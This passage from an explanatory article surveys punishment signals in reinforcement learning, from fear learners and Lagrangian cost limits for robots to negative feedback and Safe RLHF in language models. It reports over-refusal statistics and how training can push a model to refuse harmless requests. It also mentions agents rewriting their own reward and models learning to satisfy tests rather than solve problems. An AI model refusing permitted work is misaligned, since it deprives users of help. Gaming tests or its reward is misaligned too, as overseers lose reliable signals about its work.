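A single, well-chosen reward can often produce the same behaviour at the end of training as two learners. Given any rule that picks one action in each state, a designer could set a reward of 0 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it, and a perfect single learner would follow the rule. This method is impractical because the designer would have to know the rule already, but simpler changes often work. In the T-shaped maze, doubling the pain of each cell raises the total penalty for the right arm to at least 1, which makes the left arm the better choice for an ordinary Q-learner. A penalty for being close to walls produces the same kind of margin around them as worst-case predictions do.

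Mahajan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a single system more sensitive to punishment might behave like theirs, and they do not argue that a fear system is necessary. Their case for one is partly biological, since researchers have located fear learning in the brain much more reliably than any general sensitivity to punishment.

The advantage during learning is harder to reproduce with one fixed penalty. Flexible fear is strong while the agent is still often surprised and later weakens by itself, whereas a doubled penalty stays doubled after the agent has learned its way around. A schedule could imitate this decline, but the schedules that engineers use for collision penalties rise as the agent improves. Strong early fear suits a real machine that a few crashes would destroy, provided the fear is not so strong that the machine never finds its goal.

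Separate learners are also easier to adjust. The TurtleBot3 uses different discount factors for reward and punishment, so it can pursue a distant goal without avoiding walls that are still far away. A single learner has to use one discount factor for both, although a designer could get some of the same effect by penalising the robot only when it is close to a wall.

### Pain that is hard to override

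In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern asks why pain hurts, when a neutral warning would carry the same information. People could consider a warning and dismiss it, but they mostly cannot dismiss pain. Gwern argues that they plan too badly to be trusted with that choice. Their predictions of reward are fast but fallible, and evolution corrects them only through death, which is too slow to teach an individual anything. Painfulness checks these predictions within a single lifetime by tying them to the actual condition of the body.

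The essay considers a mind that would enjoy running across burning sand because it expects water on the other side. Nothing is lost if the plan is sound, but if there is no water, the mind has no signal to make it stop and might run in circles until it is crippled.

The essay's best evidence comes from Paul Brand, a surgeon who spent years developing gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat for people who could not feel pain, such as leprosy patients. The wearers ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. When the system gave electric shocks instead, some wearers switched it off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on.

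Brand's experience is a good argument against mere warnings, but it doesn't show that punishment needs its own learner. An ordinary penalty differs from a warning light because it is part of what the agent maximises. Switching the shocks off is like an agent rewriting its own reward, which is a danger however many learners the agent has. Gwern also allows that people can force themselves through pain when enough is at stake, such as sawing off a trapped hand to survive. An agent that maximises a single total of reward and punishment would also accept pain for a large enough reward.

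Mahajan and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with separate learning, greater rewards cannot erase the memory of punishment. In their model the memory does survive, because rewards never enter the estimate of pain, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. In the earlier example, with ω at 0.5, multiplying both Q-values by ten gives going forward a score of 2.5 and withdrawing 1.7, so the agent goes forward although it expects as much pain as before. Similarly, if the TurtleBot3's reward for reaching its goal were 50 instead of 5, the reward learner would steer the robot even right beside a wall, anywhere within about 230 steps of the goal.

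Wang and Uchibe contrast their approach with methods that set an explicit limit on harm. Those methods focus on preventing failures, whereas a reward-punishment learner learns from them. A designer who wants to keep an injury rare therefore needs a limit that holds however large the task's reward is.

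## Limiting harm and letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer can state such a limit directly, for example that at most 2% of trips may end in a collision, and leave the training program to find the penalty that enforces it. The agent then receives two numbers after each step. One is the reward for the task. The other, called the cost, measures harm, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent has to

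maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Researchers call a task in this form a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.)

### Two routes and one limit

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which pays 10 but ends in a collision on 5% of trips, or a slow route, which pays 8 and has no collisions. The limit is 2%. A robot that always goes fast breaks the limit, and one that always goes slow earns less than the limit allows. The best policy picks a route at random before each trip and goes fast 40% of the time. The robot then collides on 0.4 × 5% = 2% of trips and earns

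0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty of λ for each collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05λ and the slow one 8, so the two are equal when λ is 40. The robot always goes fast when λ is below 40, colliding on 5% of trips, and always goes slow when λ is above 40, earning 8. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes has the same value, so the robot has no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit.

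The figure of 40 still measures how much the robot would gain for each additional collision allowed. If the designer relaxed the limit from 2% to 3%, the robot could go fast 60% of the time and earn 9.2, which is 0.4 more. Gaining 0.4 from one extra percentage point of risk works out to 40 for each additional collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the adjustable penalty a "learned price of constraint violation".

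### A penalty that follows the harm

The usual way to find the price combines reward and cost in one formula, called the Lagrangian after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as the penalty for each unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to increase L. After each round of experience, the program also changes the penalty:

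λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η is a learning rate. The penalty rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. Hand-made schedules raise the penalty by a timetable or by progress at the task, whereas this rule responds to the harm itself.

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips in each round, η is 30, the penalty λ starts at 0, and the number of collisions always matches the average. The robot takes the fast route for 45 rounds, and each round adds 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 to the penalty, until it reaches 40.5. By then the robot has had about 225 collisions, compared with the 90 allowed under the limit. It switches to the slow route, the collisions stop, and the penalty falls by 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 to 39.9, so the robot takes the fast route again. From then on the penalty cycles through 40.5, 39.9, 40.8, 40.2 and 39.6.

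The robot now goes fast in two rounds out of every five, so its collision rate averages exactly 2% over the cycle. But in any single round the rate is either 5% or 0, so when training stops, the robot will either always go fast or always go slow. A smaller η would shrink the swings in the penalty, but the robot would still switch between speeds, and the penalty would take longer to reach 40.

The penalty can jump in a similar way. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that if the policy stays fixed, the exact solution for λ is 0 when cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value when cost is above it. The update avoids this jump by changing λ in small steps.

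A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, so in practice harm tends to rise and fall around the limit. The penalty grows as long as harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm falls to the limit. By then the penalty is larger than necessary, and it pushes harm well below the limit. The penalty then shrinks until harm rises past the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

In many tasks, behaviour changes more gradually with the penalty than it does in the choice between two routes. If the robot can drive at any speed, each penalty may lead to a different speed, and one of those speeds may meet the limit exactly. A learning method that rewards random behaviour also makes the change more gradual. If the robot picks each route with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, a fixed penalty of about 48 makes it go fast 40% of the time. The designer still has to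 find this penalty, which depends on how strongly the method rewards randomness.

### From constrained policy optimisation to PID control

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the agent within its limit at every update instead of waiting for a penalty to catch up. Their method, CPO, looks only at policies close to the current one. Among these it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. They proved that the true cost after an update is at most

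d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the average difference between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step.

The guarantee is weak at common values of the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the term added to the limit is about 1,400 × ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 140 above the limit, although an agent that incurs at most 1 unit of cost per step can accumulate at most 100 after discounting. In practice, the method depends on accurate estimates.

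OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) put this to the test. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that change the policy a little at a time. The tests covered 18 environments, with three training runs in each and a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. A step with any unsafe contact counted as 1. The table gives each result relative to PPO without a limit:

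| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with adjusting penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with adjusting penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The adjusting penalties nearly met the limit and CPO did not, the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues found. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations. But the two methods that obeyed the limit earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward. With a four-legged robot, PPO with an adjusting penalty earned an average reward of 0, so it stayed safe without doing the task.

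Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attacked the waves. They recognised the ordinary update as integral control, a method that reacts only to the accumulated error, and added the other two parts of the PID controllers that engineers use in thermostats and motors:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

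The excess is the measured cost minus the limit, and the three K's are constants. The K_P term shrinks as harm falls toward the limit, so the penalty can start to fall before harm reaches it. The K_D term adds to the penalty whenever harm is rising, even below the limit, so it can prevent some violations.

In one test, a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. The ordinary penalty update made the cost oscillate widely. Making the update 100 times faster removed the oscillations but lowered the reward, because the penalty jumped between extremes and disrupted learning. Adding the K_P term to the slower update damped most of the oscillations and kept the reward high.

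Stooke and colleagues also addressed the scale of the rewards. If both routes in the example gave ten times the reward, the matching penalty would be 400, and the robot would go fast for 445 rounds before the penalty exceeded that level. They rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this change, learning proceeded almost identically in a test with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller.

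Later findings on PID control are mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, also found that PID control reduced the waves. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary adjusting penalty, even after a lot of tuning.

### Recent comparisons

The largest direct comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 2,480 agents on eight simulated tasks. For each task they tried 25 fixed penalties, ten times each, and picked the one that best matched the limit. They then compared it with the ordinary update and a PID update at two limits. These are the average results for two of the tasks, with the reward first and the cost second:

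| Task and limit | Best fixed penalty | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Reaching goals, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Two-legged walker, limit 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Two-legged walker, limit 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. Judged only on average cost, though, the ordinary update did well. It met the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and missed by less than 3 in each of the other four. The fixed penalty and the PID update each met the limit in nine. The ordinary update also needed no search, whereas finding the fixed penalty took 250 training runs per task.

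The comparison is less fair to PID control. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, which omitted the K_D term and multiplied the accumulated excess by 0.0001, compared with a learning rate of 0.035 for the ordinary update. The PID penalty may have risen too slowly.

Individual runs also differed widely from these averages. In one task with a limit of 400, agents with the best fixed penalty had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have gone far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

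Yu and colleagues do something similar by making the penalty start early. Their program calculates a new penalty from each batch of episodes instead of adding to the old one. If every episode had the same cost c, the formula would reduce to

λ = 0.1 × (2c − d)

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 10. With a limit of 25, the penalty begins at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. When costs vary, episodes with high reward count for more, so the penalty is larger if the agent earns its reward by taking risks.

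PPO with the ordinary update exceeded the limit in 38.7% of recorded updates on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 6.7% for the new method. On a two-legged robot, the rates were 41.7% and 13.0%. The four-legged robot's final reward was almost the same under both methods (3,206 and 3,200). The early start explains only part of this improvement, since a simpler version with a fixed early start still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

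They also tested the method on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent works from camera images. The method met the limit on average in all 18 settings, while PPO with a PID penalty met it in nine. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the PID version was never more than 5% over the limit, and a controller that aims exactly at the limit should finish slightly above it about half the time. More impressively, the new method earned a higher reward in 17 of the 18 settings, although the PID results came from archived runs.

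One drawback is that the new penalty does not accumulate. In the simple case above, if a task needed a penalty of 5 to hold the cost at the limit of 25, the cost would settle above the limit. The ordinary update would instead keep raising the penalty until the agent complied.

An adjusting penalty also leaves the designer with settings to choose. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns that setting the starting penalty or learning rate too high can lead to low reward, and that setting either too low can lead to violations. The right range varies widely between environments. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest fixed penalty at which agents kept more than three-quarters of their penalty-free return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in another two.

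Researchers are still proposing new ways to update the penalty. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate penalty for each state. The network can therefore penalise danger only where it occurs, but it can also penalise safe states near a hazard.

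### Is a limit easier to state than a price?

OpenAI argues for limits on harm with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of setting the fine in advance, and the program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. They also expect a rule against hitting people to transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular product. The delivery robot's 2% limit would not need to change if the robot's reward for deliveries rose tenfold, whereas a fixed penalty would have to rise too.

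Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and they prefer to include a large enough penalty in the reward. Ray and colleagues accept that mistakes in the cost function can make an agent unsafe, but say a program could learn costs from human judgements, as is already done with rewards. This method is therefore an option for both costs and rewards, but it doesn't make either easy to specify.

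The designer also has to choose the limit, and that choice implies a value for each avoided collision, even if the designer never checks it. In the two-route example, a limit of 2% values each avoided collision at 40. If the slow route's reward were 5 instead of 8, the same limit would imply a value of 100, and if it were 9.9, a value of only 2. In that last case, the robot would still go fast 40% of the time, although going slow on every trip would reduce its average reward by just 0.04. Few designers would want those collisions. They can catch the problem by checking the final value of λ and tightening the limit if avoiding more collisions would sacrifice little reward.

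Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that below some level of harm, further reductions no longer make a system usefully safer. This argument is reasonable for wear on a motor but not for injuries to people. There is also no single natural limit to use. Safety Gym's limit of 25 has become a convention, but for the velocity tasks Spoor and colleagues recommend testing limits of both 5 and 400, because the reward an agent gives up for a little more safety can differ greatly between these two limits.

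### Average limits and worst cases

The standard limit applies to average cost, so it allows individual disasters. An agent limited to 25 unsafe steps per episode could have 24 episodes without any and then one with 600, for an average of 24. *Saute RL* measured the difference during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
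|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID penalty | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID penalty cut the average cost by almost a third, but its worst episodes were worse than those of an agent with no limit. The method in the fourth row limits the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. All five scored similarly on the task.

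*SHAPO* (2026), which makes policy updates more cautious, also found that several existing methods lowered the average cost but did not consistently reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

A limit on the worst cases helps most when harm varies in size. If each trip either ends in a collision or doesn't, the limit is equivalent to a stricter average limit. For example, requiring an average of at most 0.5 collisions over the worst 1% of trips means allowing collisions on at most 0.5% of all trips. The delivery robot could then go fast 10% of the time.

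### Violations during training and limits near zero

With the ordinary update, a penalty that starts at 0 stays there until harm exceeds the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the current value of λ may permit an unsafe policy at any stage of training, so the method may be unsuitable where safety matters from the start. According to Ray and colleagues, agents that learn only from fresh experience, with no model of the world and no replay buffer, must continue to have unsafe experiences to learn about them. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by simulating the next few steps.

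If the limit is set to zero, the ordinary update can raise the penalty but never lower it, because measured cost can't be negative. A single unlucky collision then makes the agent permanently more cautious. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reduced Safety Gym's limit from 25 to 0, the Lagrangian methods became unstable and could not earn a reasonable reward. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes poor results at low limits to errors in the agent's estimates of future cost, which matter more when little harm is allowed.

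Agents can also keep colliding under a limit of zero. The two constrained methods that kept hitting hazards in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' comparison had this limit. A strict limit is therefore not enough to prevent frequent violations, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues blame generous limits for the violations in such methods. The penalty may have grown too slowly to matter, because the first collision ended each episode in their version of the task and so kept the cost to at most 1 per episode.

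A limit slightly above zero is hard to enforce because the program observes so few collisions. Suppose the limit is one collision in a million trips and the program updates the penalty after each round of 1,000 trips. Nearly every round has no collisions and lowers the penalty slightly. A round with one collision has a collision rate 1,000 times the limit, so it raises the penalty 999 times as much as a collision-free round lowers it. The penalty then takes 999 collision-free rounds, or almost a million trips, to return to its earlier value.

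## Scaling negative feedback in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the agent, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens are its policy. A bad mark on the finished answer corresponds to the robot's collision. A program may find that a sum is wrong or that code fails a test, or a person or another model may judge the answer harmful or dishonest. As with the robot, the mark comes after the mistake. Usually every token in the answer receives the same mark, including tokens that were fine.

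### What a negative score does

Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. For a question x and a sampled answer y with score R, the model's weights move in the direction

R × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gave that answer, and ∇ log π is the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. A score of +1 makes the answer more probable and a score of −1 makes it less probable.

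Suppose a model chooses between three answers to 17 × 6, with probabilities of 0.5 for 112, 0.3 for 102 (the correct answer), and 0.2 for 96. It answers 112 and receives −1. Each probability is computed from a raw number called a logit. With a step size of 1, the formula lowers the logit of 112 by 1 − 0.5 and raises the logits of 102 and 96 by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of 112 falls to 0.32, while 102 rises to 0.43 and 96 to 0.26. Most of the probability that 112 loses goes to whichever other answer was already more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the model had started with 0.1 on 102 and 0.4 on 96, the same penalty would have raised 96 to 0.59 and 102 only to 0.11.

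### A penalty with no floor

The logarithm of a probability has no lowest value. It is −2.3 at one in ten and −13.8 at one in a million, so a model trained to lower the log-probability of a wrong answer can always reduce its loss by making that answer less probable. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loss has no lower limit and that its slope with respect to the probability has no upper limit. The slope with respect to the logit is 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so it never exceeds 1, but it approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

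Negative feedback does little damage while the model learns from newly generated answers, because it seldom produces an answer it has learned to avoid. If it trains on stored answers, the same mistake is penalised again on every pass. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), these repeated penalties drive the logits towards minus infinity and eventually cause degenerate behaviour.

Liu and colleagues replace log p with p for wrong answers, which changes the push on the logit to p × (1 − p):

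| Probability of the wrong answer | Push using log p | Push using p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

They tested this on stored answers to 3,000 maths problems, with a weight of 1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. A small model averaged 37.0% on seven maths tests, compared with 25.6% when it learned from the correct answers alone. The second version used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the gap. Larger penalties made almost no difference. Over three runs each, penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2%.

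Clipping is the more common safeguard. PPO, for example, typically stops lowering a token's probability once it is 20% below its value when the model wrote the answer. This limits how fast the probability falls but sets no floor, so ten such rounds could still reduce it to 11% of its original value.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that clipping also leaves the score unchanged. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets 3.87 and the 15 wrong ones get −0.26 each, while a lone wrong answer gets −3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every normalised score is 0 and the program penalises none of them. The penalty therefore depends on how rare the mistake is in the group, regardless of how bad it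 is.

Researchers disagree about which penalties destabilize training. According to *BAPO* (2025), penalties on tokens to which the model already assigns low probability can make the updates explode. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), training collapsed unless the program also dropped penalties on samples to which the model assigned very high probability. In *GAW-PO* (2026), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, roughly halving the penalty on every rejected token recovered much of the stability, but concentrating the penalty on the tokens containing the errors led to a score 13 points higher on a programming test.

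### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues separated the two halves of the signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems with eight answers to each. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones. A third used both but multiplied the reward for correct answers by 0.1. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high pass@256 requires variety. The results, in per cent, include GRPO for comparison:

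| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalties alone came close to GRPO in accuracy and cost nothing in variety. A reward for one correct solution pushes down every other solution, including correct ones the model happened not to write, whereas a penalty leaves the alternatives in play. (AIME has only 30 problems, so 56.7 and 53.3% differ by a single problem.)

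The method works because the model could usually produce the right answer before training. It solved 97% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so penalizing wrong answers could shift probability to correct ones. A test on Qwen3-4B supports this explanation. That model scored 94.5% on MATH with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched on. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the mode off. Learning only from wrong answers raised its score to 94.0%, while learning only from correct ones brought no improvement. They used only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and a model without that knowledge would probably gain less.

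After several hundred updates, performance declined in the version trained only with negative feedback, but not in the version that also gave positive feedback a small weight.

Later work has mostly adjusted the balance between positive and negative feedback. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives each a separate strength and reports a modest gain over GRPO, from an average of 36.8% to 38.9% across five tests. *EAPO* (2026) studied open-ended questions instead of mathematics and found that negative-only training raised rewards faster and produced longer answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, on the grounds that a model learns more from near misses than from random errors. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that a method aimed directly at pass@k gives weight only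 to an answer that is the sole success in its group, so it does not penalize failures at all.

#### When only the failures are certain

The strongest case for penalties comes from tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied programming problems that come with a few public tests. A program that fails any of these tests is certainly wrong, but 21 to 65% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the problem set. Rewarding every pass would therefore teach the model to satisfy the tests rather than solve the problem.

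Their method, NOPO, penalises failed answers but doesn't reward those that pass. The penalty shrinks once an answer becomes less probable than it is under a reference copy of the model. The program also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed, so failures receive a quarter of the penalty if four of 16 answers pass, and none if no answer passes. In the second case, the group contains no better answer for the model to move towards.

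On five sets of problems, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9% within 16 attempts after this training, compared with 50.7% for the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues, 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% with no training. The longer comparison on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, shows when it is worth using:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
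| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better for someone who wants one answer. NOPO helps when a user can generate many programs and can pick out the good one. It also needs a check that catches most failures. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, at least 95% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only about one wrong answer in ten. With this check, the larger of the two models did slightly better with GRPO than with NOPO.

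### A separate score for harm

Unlike a wrong answer to a sum, a harmful answer can also be helpful, because it may be exactly what the user asked for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people give one overall verdict, they have to decide for themselves how much harm outweighs a given amount of help.

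In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with 0 as the border between harmless and harmful. They then used an adjusting penalty, of the kind used for robots, to keep the average harm score below a limit. Raters agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave a single overall judgement (62%).

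After three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on a test set heavy with dangerous requests. Human raters scored the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the best, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusting penalty.

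The harm score can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a dangerous one in the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the method offers no formal guarantee, and adds a statistical test to check that the limit holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is writing.

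#### Two ways to break the adjusting penalty

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, set two limits for a small model that reads text and images. The model should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. An off-the-shelf model scored its answers. Harm on new prompts fell only from 8.9% to 7.6%, because the scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%. The penalty for refusing therefore kept rising even though refusals were already under the limit, and this counteracted the penalty for harm. The penalties adjust according to average scores, which can be wrong even when the scorer ranks answers well.

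The other fault is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 minus the harm score. The rewards are then 0.8 and 0.4, which GRPO converts to +1 and −1. Subtracting a penalty of 4 times the harm score changes the rewards to 0 and −2, but GRPO again converts them to +1 and −1. No increase in the penalty would change what the model learns from these answers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardising reward and harm separately before applying the penalty.

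Han combined that correction with another that adjusted the scorer's averages to match labelled examples. Harm fell to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. On an unfamiliar set of attacks that hide the request in an image, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, but this was measured on only 100 test questions.

One of Han's checks suggests that the value an adjusting penalty settles at may not work as well when it is fixed from the start. In a single run with a different scorer, the harm penalty peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42, and harm ended at 7.6%. A fixed penalty of 2 gave 8.1%, but a fixed penalty of 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly better than no limit. The high penalty early in the run seems to have been what reduced harm.

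### Refusal as standing still

A model that refuses every request never receives a penalty for harm. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1, an answer marked harmful loses 9, and a refusal earns 0. If p is the chance of a harmful mark, the expected reward for answering is (1 − p) − 9p, so the model does best to refuse whenever p exceeds 10%. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but a judge that reacts to the word "kill" could mark answers to it harmful more than 10% of the time. Once the model always refuses such questions, the judge has no answers to score, so training can't correct the model if it has overestimated p.

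Researchers call this over-refusal, and how common it is depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older collection, and 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of prompts designed to look dangerous. A smaller penalty in training would not reduce refusals caused by a separate filter. On another difficult collection, such a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused only a further 6.2%.

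Safer models tend to refuse more harmless prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between how well models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. The correlation describes how companies have trained their models so far, and other combinations of safety and refusal rates are possible. When Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, harm fell to 5.0%, about the same as with the corrected limits, but the model refused 25% of harmless requests instead of 4%.

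Remedies for over-refusal resemble rewarding a robot for moving. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts by averaging the scores of two judges, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. With only the second judge, a model could score well by giving useless answers that contain no refusal phrases, much as a car rewarded for moving can shuffle back and forth.

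### Fallible judges and harmless accidents

Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a bumper has been hit, and judges disagree most about the harmful answers that the penalty is meant to prevent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two automatic judges across many models. Their measurements of over-refusal had a correlation of 0.99, but their measurements of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36. In Safe RLHF, the harm model correctly picked the more harmful of two answers about three-quarters of the time.

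Human checks find similar gaps. One person labelled 200 answers from Han's experiments without seeing the main judge's verdicts. After adjustment for how the answers were chosen, the judge had flagged 72% of the answers the person considered harmful, and the person agreed with 81% of the judge's flags. The same judge supplied the labels for correcting the scorer and then measured the result, so any consistent mistake it made could have gone unnoticed. Han's best safeguard was to repeat the correction with labels from a different model, which gave a similar result.

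These penalties apply only to behaviour the judge detects, and dishonesty is even harder to detect. A false statement reads the same whether or not the model had the correct information, so a judge who sees only the answer can penalise falsehood but can't reliably tell deception from error.

Language models have an advantage over robots because their mistakes in training usually hurt nobody. A program can draw 16 answers to the same dangerous request, score them and delete them, whereas repeated falls down a staircase would damage a robot. Language models therefore have less need for strong early fear, and designers can let them make mistakes. Mistakes can still do harm if the model has access to real systems during training, or if people have to read its answers. Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings for their raters to reduce the stress of the work. Badly scaled penalties can also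 ruin the model itself, but engineers can go back to a saved copy.

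## From named obstacles to harms nobody listed

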